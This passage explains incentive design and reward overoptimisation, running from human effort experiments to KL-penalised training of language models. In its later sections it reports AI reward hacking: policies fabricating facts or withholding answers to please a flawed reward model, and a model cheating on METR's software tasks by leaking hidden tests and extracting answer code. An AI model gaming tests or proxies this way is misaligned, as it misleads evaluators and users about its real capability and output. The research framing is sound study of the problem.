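Björkegren and colleagues assumed that behaviour changes linearly with pay, and used this assumption to design a scoring rule for their Kenyan phone users. To estimate the costs, they compared each person's behaviour in weeks when they paid her to change it with her behaviour in weeks without incentives, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given week. Under a quadratic cost, each cent of pay changes a behaviour by one divided by its cost coefficient. Paying one cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, whereas paying one cent per weekend call to somebody outside their contacts led to only 1.2 more calls.

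People usually find new ways to manipulate a rule over time, which a one-week challenge would miss. To allow for this, the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant at the start.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. Some people faced a standard rule, a regression limited to three behaviours. Others faced a *strategy-robust* rule, whose weights minimise the error after everyone has responded to them. To identify high earners, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents per outgoing text. The estimated cost entry for texts was about a seventeenth of the entry for calls, so the robust rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents but the payment for calls only to 0.54.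 Frankel and Kartik recommend this kind of deliberate underuse.

The researchers also used the quadratic model to predict each rule's error once people could see the weights. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the rule paid a person and what it should have paid her.

| What the rule had to identify | Standard rule, predicted | Standard rule, actual | Robust rule, predicted | Robust rule, actual |
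|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.66 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| Intelligence | 5.15 | 5.32 | 5.12 | 5.14 |
| Phone activity | 3.32 | 5.76 | 2.59 | 4.01 |
| All three combined | 4.34 | 4.93 | 3.85 | 4.31 |

The robust rule did better than the standard rule on all three targets, as the model predicted, and its combined error was 13% lower. The model was much less reliable in predicting the size of the errors, overestimating the standard rule's error for income by 80 cents and underestimating its error for phone activity by $2.44. Something besides manipulation contributed to the second miss, because the standard rule's error for activity had already risen from $2.40 in the baseline data to $3.66 among people who couldn't see the weights.

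Even the 13% is uncertain, because the combined errors differ by only 62 cents and have standard errors of 51 and 41 cents. Most of that difference comes from phone activity, which is a summary of the phone data. Three behaviours explained 62% of the variation in activity, but less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, so neither rule could lose much accuracy on those two targets.

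The estimated costs can also be used to check the response formula directly. Dividing the standard rule's weights for income by the cost entries gives a predicted change of about 1 more outgoing call, 11 fewer outgoing texts and 2 more incoming texts a week. People who could see how the app judged income made 12 more calls, sent 16 fewer texts and received 12 fewer. The standard errors are 9, 15 and 19, so these changes are consistent with both the formula and no response at all.

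People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts. These changes are just as uncertain, but both are in the opposite direction from what the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the agent knows the signal gradient m, and people who have to guess it may respond in ways we can't predict from C.

This experiment can't test the mix of real and false improvement either, because sending fewer texts doesn't raise anybody's income and all of the response is manipulation. Nor does it test the straight line, since the method estimates a single slope for each behaviour. It does show that a quadratic model can help a designer to choose between two rules even when it predicts their errors poorly. To make that choice, she mainly needs to know which behaviours are easiest to change. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online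 workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the estimates from the experiment. (These results, too, come from the 2020 version. The latest revision is *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).)

### When paying people lowers their performance

Every increase in the piece rate raised the average score in the button-pressing experiment. As the previous section showed, a higher reward never lowers the signal if the agent weighs it against a cost function that stays fixed, whatever the shape of that function. So if people do worse when they are paid more, the reward must have changed something that the model treats as fixed, and replacing the quadratic cost with a cubic or exponential one wouldn't explain the result.

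Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* that people who were paid more performed better than people who were paid less, but that some paid groups did worse than people who received nothing. A possible explanation is that an offer of money replaces whatever motivated people to try without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does 30 units of work unpaid, that any offer of money lowers this to 24, and that each cent of reward then adds 4 units. A principal who compares no pay with 1 cent sees output fall from 30 to 28. If she extended that line, she would expect 10 units at 10 cents, but the agent would do 64. Output rises in a straight line with the reward, but the line starts at 24 rather than at the unpaid baseline of 30. She would measure the right slope if she compared 1 cent with 2 cents.

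DellaVigna and Pope included the 0.1-cent bonus to test whether such a tiny bonus reduces motivation, and found no evidence that it did. If it had, people would have scored less than the fitted cost functions predicted, but the exponential function predicted the score exactly. On average, the 208 academic experts who forecast the results expected 1,657 points, but the actual score was 1,883. About 35% of them expected people to do worse than with no bonus.

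Button pressing may be a poor test of whether low pay reduces motivation, since few people enjoy it enough to have much motivation to lose. DellaVigna and Pope therefore also combined six earlier papers that compared very low pay with no pay, including Gneezy and Rustichini's. Some found that effort fell and others that it rose. On average, very low pay reduced effort by 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they weighted the papers by citations, the reduction grew to 0.44, so the most cited papers show a much larger effect than the evidence as a whole. Small payments probably do reduce effort in some settings, but a principal shouldn't expect this by default.

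Replications of a related experiment also gave a mixed result overall, according to FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in a public record of replications. Heyman and Ariely had argued that people treat cash differently from gifts when deciding how much effort to make. The two replications, with 3,302 participants in total, did confirm that the value of a reward matters more to people when it is cash than when it is goods.

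Very large rewards may cause a different problem. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) paid people in the United States and India to do various tasks, with rewards ranging from small to very large relative to their usual earnings. With some important exceptions, people did worse when the reward was very large. The psychological research behind the study suggests that too much motivation can harm performance. If so, a higher β can reduce what the agent achieves with a given amount of effort, whereas the quadratic model assumes that the signal depends only on her action.

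Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested very high stakes on 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using questions that tend to produce reasoning errors. The students spent 40% longer on the questions than when the stakes were lower, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Ariely and colleagues reported a decline in performance, but they used different tasks, so this result neither confirms nor refutes theirs. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that very large rewards reliably improve performance on difficult mental tasks, but they are weaker evidence that such rewards usually make it worse.

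The Nairobi result suggests that a response can also flatten because extra effort achieves little. In the button-pressing experiment, effort and output were the same thing, so DellaVigna and Pope could attribute the curve to a steep cost. The Nairobi students' response times show that they made more effort, but it achieved little. A principal who sees only the score can't tell whether the agent has hardly changed what she does because the cost is steep, or may be working much harder for almost no benefit to anyone.

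## Does the model fit how AI systems respond to training on a reward?

DellaVigna and Pope had to infer the effort cost of pressing buttons from how fast people pressed them. A developer who trains a language model on a reward often knows the effort cost exactly, because she wrote it into the training objective. That objective is usually the average reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and the penalty plays the role of effort cost.

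Some developers use no penalty, and then the number of training steps limits how far the model moves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The square root of the divergence therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, much as a quadratic agent's response grows in proportion to β. Adding a penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

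Limited capability can also act as a cost, since training can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. But when Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. Greater capability did not act like a lower cost in that comparison, although two model sizes are weak evidence.

### KL divergence as a quadratic cost

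Let δ be a list of small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at the baseline is zero. The Taylor argument for effort cost then applies:

KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ.

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly each parameter affects what the model writes. Each diagonal entry is the squared proportional change in an answer's probability per unit change in one parameter, averaged over the answers the model gives. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of these proportional changes for two different parameters. A parameter that hardly affects the output can move a long way in training at little effort cost.

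Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time, and its only parameter is the probability of "yes". F is then 4. If training raises the probability to 60%, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), almost exactly the true value. If training raises it to 90%, the estimate is 0.32 nats and the true value is 0.37. If the model starts out answering "yes" only 1% of the time, F is 101, so the same small change in the probability produces about 25 times as much KL divergence.

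If the penalty has weight λ, the cost matrix is C = λF. The response is then δ* = (1/λ)F⁻¹m, where m is the slope of the average reward with respect to each parameter. The inverse of the penalty weight, η = 1/λ, therefore acts as the reward strength.

### The exact response, and three answers

If an AI model can assign any probability to each answer, the quadratic approximation is unnecessary. Each answer has a *proxy reward* r̂, the score used in training, and a true utility u. The policy that maximises average proxy reward minus KL/η gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀exp(ηr̂), where π₀ is its baseline probability. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats this as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

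When η rises slightly, the probability of an answer grows in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds the current average. Multiplying each answer's change in probability by its utility and adding up gives

dE[u]/dη = E[u(r̂ − E[r̂])] = Cov(u, r̂),

where E and Cov are the average and the covariance under the *current* policy. Putting r̂ in place of u shows that the average proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r̂), which is never negative. The local model freezes the covariance at its baseline value, which is what gᵀC⁻¹m becomes in this setting.

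In an invented example, a model has three possible answers with baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their utilities are 0, 1 and −5. The proxy reward matches the utility for the first two answers but is far too high for the third.

| η | Share of third answer | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | True utility | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
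| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.669 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.364 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 44% | 2.61 | 1.84 | −1.64 | 1.20 |

The baseline covariance is 0.236, so the straight line rises by 0.236 per unit of η. It reaches a utility of 1.20 at η = 3, although no answer has a utility above 1. True utility peaks near η = 1.1, where the covariance reaches zero, and falls back to its starting level by about η = 1.8.

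The quadratic approximation of the cost is much more accurate than the linear approximation of the benefit. At η = 1, the quadratic formula for KL divergence is only 2% too high, but the straight line overstates the gain in utility by 35%. Average utility is exactly linear in the probabilities, as it was for Karwowski and colleagues, so the error in the gain comes entirely from the probabilities changing nonlinearly with η. Each unit increase in η multiplies the odds of the third answer against the second by e², or about 7.4. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that the impact of a flawed proxy grows exponentially as the developer loosens the penalty.

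A check at the baseline would probably miss the problem, because proxy reward and utility have a correlation of 0.88 there. A tester who reads 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing the third one, and the proxy would then look perfect. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses simplifying assumptions to argue that training on a positively correlated proxy should raise the true reward. This is correct for a first step, but in the same work, a proxy trained only on numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round.

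The location of a proxy reward's errors matters more than their average size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reverse the ranking of the best answers with proxies that reverse the ranking of the worst. With errors among the best answers, performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grew. Training moves the model towards high-scoring answers, so errors among low-scoring ones soon stop mattering.

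### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall, using GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This model provided the *gold* score and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

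The researchers then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and p and q as fitted numbers, these curves described the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(p − qd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(p − q log d).

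The first curve was chosen using results for n up to 1,000, then tested on values up to 60,000, which raised the maximum KL divergence from about 6 nats to about 10. This test makes the result stronger evidence than a curve fitted to all the results at once.

The best-of-n curve matches the quadratic model with curved welfare. Near the baseline, KL ≈ ½η²Var(r̂), so d is proportional to η, and a parabola in d is also a parabola in reward strength. The gold score peaks at d = p/(2q) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But the match holds only to this order. Best-of-n has no parameter for reward strength, even n = 2 moves the policy by 0.19 nats, and there is no reason to expect the quadratic formula for KL divergence to be accurate at 10 nats. The experiment found a parabola over a much wider range than the theory supports, which is only close to the baseline.

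The reinforcement-learning curve has no local model because its slope, p − q − q log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero. By the covariance identity, an optimally penalised policy whose rewards have well-behaved tails cannot have an unlimited slope there. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gold score initially rises by √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold for each unit of d, so by at most 1.41. Gao and colleagues note that their curve probably fails near the origin, but the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated worse. A developer can use the curve to describe a long training run, but not to work out the effect of a small reward.

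Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting either score. The formula βC⁻¹m assumes that the agent increases its reward with the least possible effort, which apparently did not happen in these training runs.

The logarithmic curve has also fit data outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence.

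### What newer measurements have changed

The 2022 study found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score achievable with each proxy. This score grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, therefore raises √log M by only 40%.

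They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2fM)}),

where f is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a budget of about log(fM), further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The limit gives a developer a rough idea of how far her data can take her, which the quadratic formulas never do. But the experiments reweighted or selected from sampled answers instead of training a policy. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M.

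In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They used the average score from two larger reward models as the gold score. They expressed the proxy and gold scores in standard deviations and calculated how much of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain.

This tests whether the mix stays constant, which the experiments on people couldn't do. Under the local model, the unbacked share equals one minus the baseline correlation for every η, if the developer measures each gain in baseline standard deviations. In one run, the share instead rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across the four combinations of policy and reward model, it ended between 41% and 66%. The researchers varied training time, not reward strength, but a developer who extrapolated from step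 50 would have badly underestimated the unbacked share.

The gold score levelled off in these runs instead of collapsing, falling by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and in single exploratory runs the decline was larger with a weaker penalty. Most of the 2022 runs had no penalty, so the smaller decline here doesn't show that newer reward models are harder to exploit.

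The quadratic model did better at predicting the direction of the response. One proxy gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty. After training on it, policies invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other proxy favoured answers that looked diligent. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and often explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy gave extra reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and policies did not do this more often after training. The model's formula, a* = βC⁻¹m, predicts no change in an activity if m is zero for that activity and its cost is not linked to other activities.

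Another of their results contradicts the assumption that only the average reward matters. In some runs, Wang and colleagues randomly audited answers, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and fining large discrepancies. They kept the audit probability times the fine rate constant, but frequent small fines still worked better than rare large ones. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by about 4 percentage points. They think this is partly because a rare, very large fine dominates a whole training update. More frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, but audits without fines added only 1.4 points at a 5% audit rate. Luck that is independent of the quadratic agent's actions doesn't change its best choice, but a training process learns from a limited sample, so noise can change the result.

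Better reward models help, though not as much as their test results suggest. In the best-of-64 experiments by Wang and colleagues, raising the training data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs cut the unbacked share from 42% to 17%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

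### When no neighbourhood is small enough

In the three-answer example, the straight line was wrong at η = 3 but reasonable at η = 0.1. It fails at every positive η if the proxy is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The average of exp(ηr̂) is then infinite for every positive η, so the policy π₀exp(ηr̂) doesn't exist, however heavy the penalty. The covariance at the baseline can still be finite, so a developer could measure it accurately and learn nothing about what a small reward will do.

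Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose that the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, and the policy gives such answers with probability 1/t. This raises the average reward by more than 1 for any large t:

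| t | Probability of the extreme answers | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

The cost shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail but not with the exponential tail. If the true utility is light-tailed, the policy in the heavy-tailed case may be no better than the starting model, because utility can't change much when the KL divergence is tiny. If the proxy's error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility is unbounded, loosening the penalty can raise utility without limit. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice. They also say that training may not find the extreme policies, which are only one family of high-scoring policies.

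A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But the radius can still be tiny. If the third answer in the example had a proxy reward of 30 instead of 3, it would make up 61% of the answers at η = 0.25.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best text they found in 1% of responses would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was a poor way to exploit the proxy. These results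 are reassuring about the two models, but they don't prove that the models' *errors* were light-tailed, and later reward models may differ.

The same distinction appears when a principal simply selects the options with the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and ask whether the two still correlate among the top scorers. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, the correlation turns negative, so choosing higher scores among the top scorers makes the outcome worse. They suggest that, with such errors, a principal whose measure has an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal should select no fewer than roughly the top half of the options. Selecting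 the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits are rough, but they imply that a high correlation at the baseline guarantees little under strong selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers still fades to zero, but the goal itself keeps rising. They call this case *benign*. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25, and the two are independent, raising a high threshold by one point raises the average goal among those above it by about 0.8 points. A covariance of 0.2 lowers this gain to 0.73, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94.

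Their heavy-tailed example is worse than the independent one. Large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selecting for the measure drives the goal to its minimum, which they call the *strong* case. The goal reaches its minimum faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. This is a single constructed example, but it means that a developer can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

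### A penalty that treats rare answers more severely

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as any reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, because a designer picks a measure that tracks her goal under ordinary behaviour. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it is under the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars earn reward for raising average traffic speed. They learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway but leaves the cars behind them stuck.

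They propose replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). Both use the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio under the new policy, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An answer that becomes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as about 7 in the KL average and 1,000 in the χ² average.

They prove that the gain in true reward is at least

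(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains in baseline standard deviations. The three-answer example, where r is 0.88, shows how this works:

| η | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in utility | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 8.0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 189 | −2.30 | −2.13 |

A developer who knew r could tell from the bound that η = 1 was safe and that η = 2 might not be. She could also train with their objective, the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ² that depends on r. In this example, the resulting policy gives the second answer 99% of the time and the third about 1%, for a utility of 0.94. With a KL penalty, utility never exceeds 0.67, because a penalty weak enough for training to eliminate the first answer also lets the third dominate.

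The result depends on r, though. A developer whose sample missed the third answer would estimate a correlation of 1. The formula would then set the penalty to zero, and the policy would give the third answer every time, for a utility of −5.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on a language model, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs, but the χ² runs varied less. The researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do, although χ² also tended to work over a wider range of weights.

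The choice of what to penalise mattered more where actions had delayed effects. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in individual actions failed to improve on the base policy there, but penalising changes in how often the system reached each situation brought a large improvement with either kind of divergence. A small δ in the model's behaviour is therefore not enough to keep a prediction local if the effects of that behaviour accumulate.

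### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

In these experiments, researchers can calculate the false share of a gain because they have a gold score. For models that work on long tasks, testers have to decide which successes are real, and their decision can greatly change the result. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a *50% time horizon*, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

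The model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
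|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its behaviour are the same in all three rows. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement of what the model can do. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the test is reliable.

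The uncertainty remains even when cheating counts as failure, which is the obvious choice for a developer who wants to reward honest work. Cheating that the testers miss still counts as success, and a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the model's score rose after further training, the developer would need to know whether its rate of undetected cheating had changed to estimate the real gain.

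## How can a reward be chosen when only nearby responses are known?

A principal rarely knows the agent's cost matrix, or how welfare curves far from the current reward. But she can change the reward slightly for some agents and compare the results, which gives her the slopes at the current reward. To recommend a much larger change, she has to assume something about how those slopes change with the reward, choose a reward that limits her losses if she is wrong, or keep measuring as she adjusts the reward.

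### What one experiment identifies

Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, consider a company that hires teenagers to sell knife sets door to door and pays them β dollars per set. If the company earns p dollars on each set before paying the seller, and sellers average y sales, a small increase in β changes profit per seller at the rate

(p − β)·dy/dβ − y.

The first term is the profit on extra sales, and the second is the higher pay on sales the seller would have made anyway. Suppose p is $40, β is $10 and y is 50. Raising β is then worthwhile if an extra dollar per set leads to more than 50/30, or about 1.7, extra sales. The company can measure this response by paying some randomly chosen sellers a little more, without knowing anything about their effort costs.

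The same experiment also predicts the response to other small changes in pay, including kinds the company has never tried.

1. A seller works until a little more effort costs her as much as it adds to the value of her expected pay. That added value is her *marginal incentive*.
2. By comparing the distribution of sales in the two groups, the company learns which results become more likely when sellers work harder.
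3. If it also knows how sellers value money, it can calculate the marginal incentive that any small change in pay would add.
4. Dividing the observed rise in sales by the rise in marginal incentive gives the response per unit of incentive. This ratio is the same for every small change, because the seller responds only to how much extra effort pays.

Suppose an extra dollar per set led to 2 more sales, and each extra sale on average made a seller 2 percentage points more likely to reach 60. For sellers who don't mind risk, a $20 bonus for reaching 60 would add 40 cents of marginal incentive, and so about 0.8 sales, which would bring in $24. If a quarter of sellers already reach 60, the bonus would cost about $5 a seller, so the company would gain $19. Raising β by a dollar would gain it only $10.

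The argument requires the agent's payoff to have a single peak and assumes that output is what the principal values. A support company that recorded only ratings in its experiment would learn only how to raise ratings, even if it also valued other things. Georgiadis and Powell find that when the agent has several activities, the principal needs more test contracts to learn how the agent substitutes one activity for another.

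### From a small change to a large one

To recommend a large change from the same two contracts, they add two assumptions. One is that each extra unit of effort shifts the distribution of results in the same way at every level of effort. The other is that a 1% rise in marginal incentive always raises effort by the same percentage, ε. If ε is 1 and effort starts from zero, this is the quadratic model. Other cost curves with two unknown numbers, such as an exponential, would also work, so the principal has to choose the curve's shape and can use the experiment only to estimate those numbers.

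One test of the method used DellaVigna and Pope's button-pressing data, including the four piece rates and two groups that received 40 or 80 cents for scoring at least 2,000 points. Each pair of contracts served in turn as the experiment, which was used to predict the average score under the other contracts.

| Contracts in the experiment | Contracts predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Two piece rates | Other piece rates | 0.66% |
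| Two bonuses | Piece rates | 0.99% |
| Two piece rates | Bonuses | 2.71% |
| One of each | All the others | 2.16% |

For comparison, average scores differed by 6.4% between contracts, so the method predicts well, and much better than a quadratic cost would. Fitting a model to all the groups gave an ε of 0.032, consistent with the steep cost that DellaVigna and Pope had estimated.

Some mixed pairs did much worse, with errors of up to 10.7%. The 10-cent piece rate and the 80-cent bonus led to average scores only 13 points apart, but people on the bonus bunched just above 2,000 points. The method divides the difference between the two score distributions by that 13-point gap, so it greatly exaggerated the effect of effort on the chance of passing 2,000. The two contracts in an experiment should therefore produce clearly different levels of effort.

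The method also can't start from zero pay, because it predicts no effort without a reward, but people pressed the buttons even without a bonus. Accounting for unpaid motivation requires data from a third contract.

In a second exercise, Georgiadis and Powell used each experiment to design a new contract. Nobody worked under these contracts, and the researchers calculated the profits from a model they had fitted to the same experiments. On average, the contracts would have achieved 68% of the extra profit available to a principal who knew everything about the workers. About two-fifths of the shortfall came from aiming for the wrong amount of effort, and the rest from paying too much for it. In a separate data-entry task, the contracts would have achieved 75% of the extra profit. The 68% measures how much can be learned about the fitted model from one experiment, and a trial with real workers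 could turn out worse.

### Agents who can gamble

The contracts Georgiadis and Powell derived pay the minimum up to a cutoff, after which pay rises, sometimes to very large sums for rare scores. This suits button pressing, where people have little opportunity to gamble, but it could work very badly for a fund manager, who can take large risks to try to reach the highest payments.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent who exerts effort, sees how well he is doing, and can then take a fair gamble with his output. The gamble costs him nothing and leaves average output unchanged. Fund managers can do something similar by adjusting the risk of their investments during the year.

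Suppose output lies between 0 and 200 units, and the contract pays nothing for the first 100 units and $2 for each one after that. An agent with 100 units would receive nothing, but if he gambles on an even chance of ending at 0 or 200, he receives $100 on average. With 150 units he would receive $100, but a gamble with a 75% chance of ending at 200 and a 25% chance of ending at 0 pays $150 on average. Whatever his output, he can gamble this way and earn an average of $1 per unit, so the contract in effect pays $1 for every unit. The principal could have offered that rate directly and avoided the swings caused by gambling.

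Barron and colleagues prove this generally. An agent gambles wherever his utility from pay curves upwards in output. The principal can always do at least as well with a contract that never makes it curve upwards, and she does strictly better if either of them dislikes risk. But the restriction costs her money. When an agent can't owe her money, the cheapest way to motivate him is usually to concentrate pay on the best results, and she can't do this because he would gamble. The best remaining contract is linear if the agent doesn't mind risk, but the reward may flatten at high output if he does.

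If gambling is costly, the best contract curves upwards slightly, and it approaches a straight line as the cost falls to zero. An agent who can move sales between periods creates the same problem, since he can bunch them where the contract pays most.

This argument for a constant β doesn't depend on the special assumptions of Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model. It also shows a limitation of small experiments. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to gamble under either of two piece rates, so comparing them can't show how readily he would gamble under a bonus.

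### When the agent has options the principal doesn't know about

An agent may be able to do things other than gamble. Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but does not know what else he can do. She wants the contract with the best worst-case result. Dütting and colleagues explain in their survey that this is a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share β of the principal's reward.

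1. For each action she knows, the principal calculates the agent's payoff, βR − c, where R is the average reward it brings her and c is its cost to him. Let U be the largest of these.
2. The agent will take an unknown action only if it gives him at least U.
3. His costs can't be negative, so his average pay must be at least U.
4. His pay is a share β of the reward and she keeps the rest, so she receives at least U(1 − β)/β.

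In the survey's running example (costs of 0, 1 and 2, average rewards of 0, 4 and 6), the guarantee is largest at a share of about 58%. At that share, U is 1.46 and the principal is guaranteed at least 1.07.

The best contract for those three actions alone is nonlinear. It pays the agent 3 when the reward is 7, the highest possible, and nothing otherwise. This earns the principal 3.5, while no linear contract earns her more than 3. Suppose the agent also has a costless action that produces the 7 slightly more than one time in six and nothing the rest of the time. He prefers it because it pays him just over 0.5 on average, while his best known action pays exactly 0.5. The principal then earns only about 0.67. Under a nonlinear contract, the agent can earn a lot from an unknown action that produces little. Carroll proved that no contract of any shape has a better guarantee than the best linear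 one.

The fourth step fails if the company pays for a signal that the agent can manipulate. If the assistant found a trick, unknown to the company, that raised ratings without helping customers, she would earn her bonus without benefiting the company. The theorem therefore supports paying a share of what the principal values, such as revenue from renewals, but not a constant amount per rating point.

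### How little a linear contract can earn

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen showed in 2019 that, with n possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best linear one. The survey describes a family of examples in which this happens. Here is a version with three actions.

| Average reward R | Cost to the agent c | R − c | Share needed | Principal keeps |
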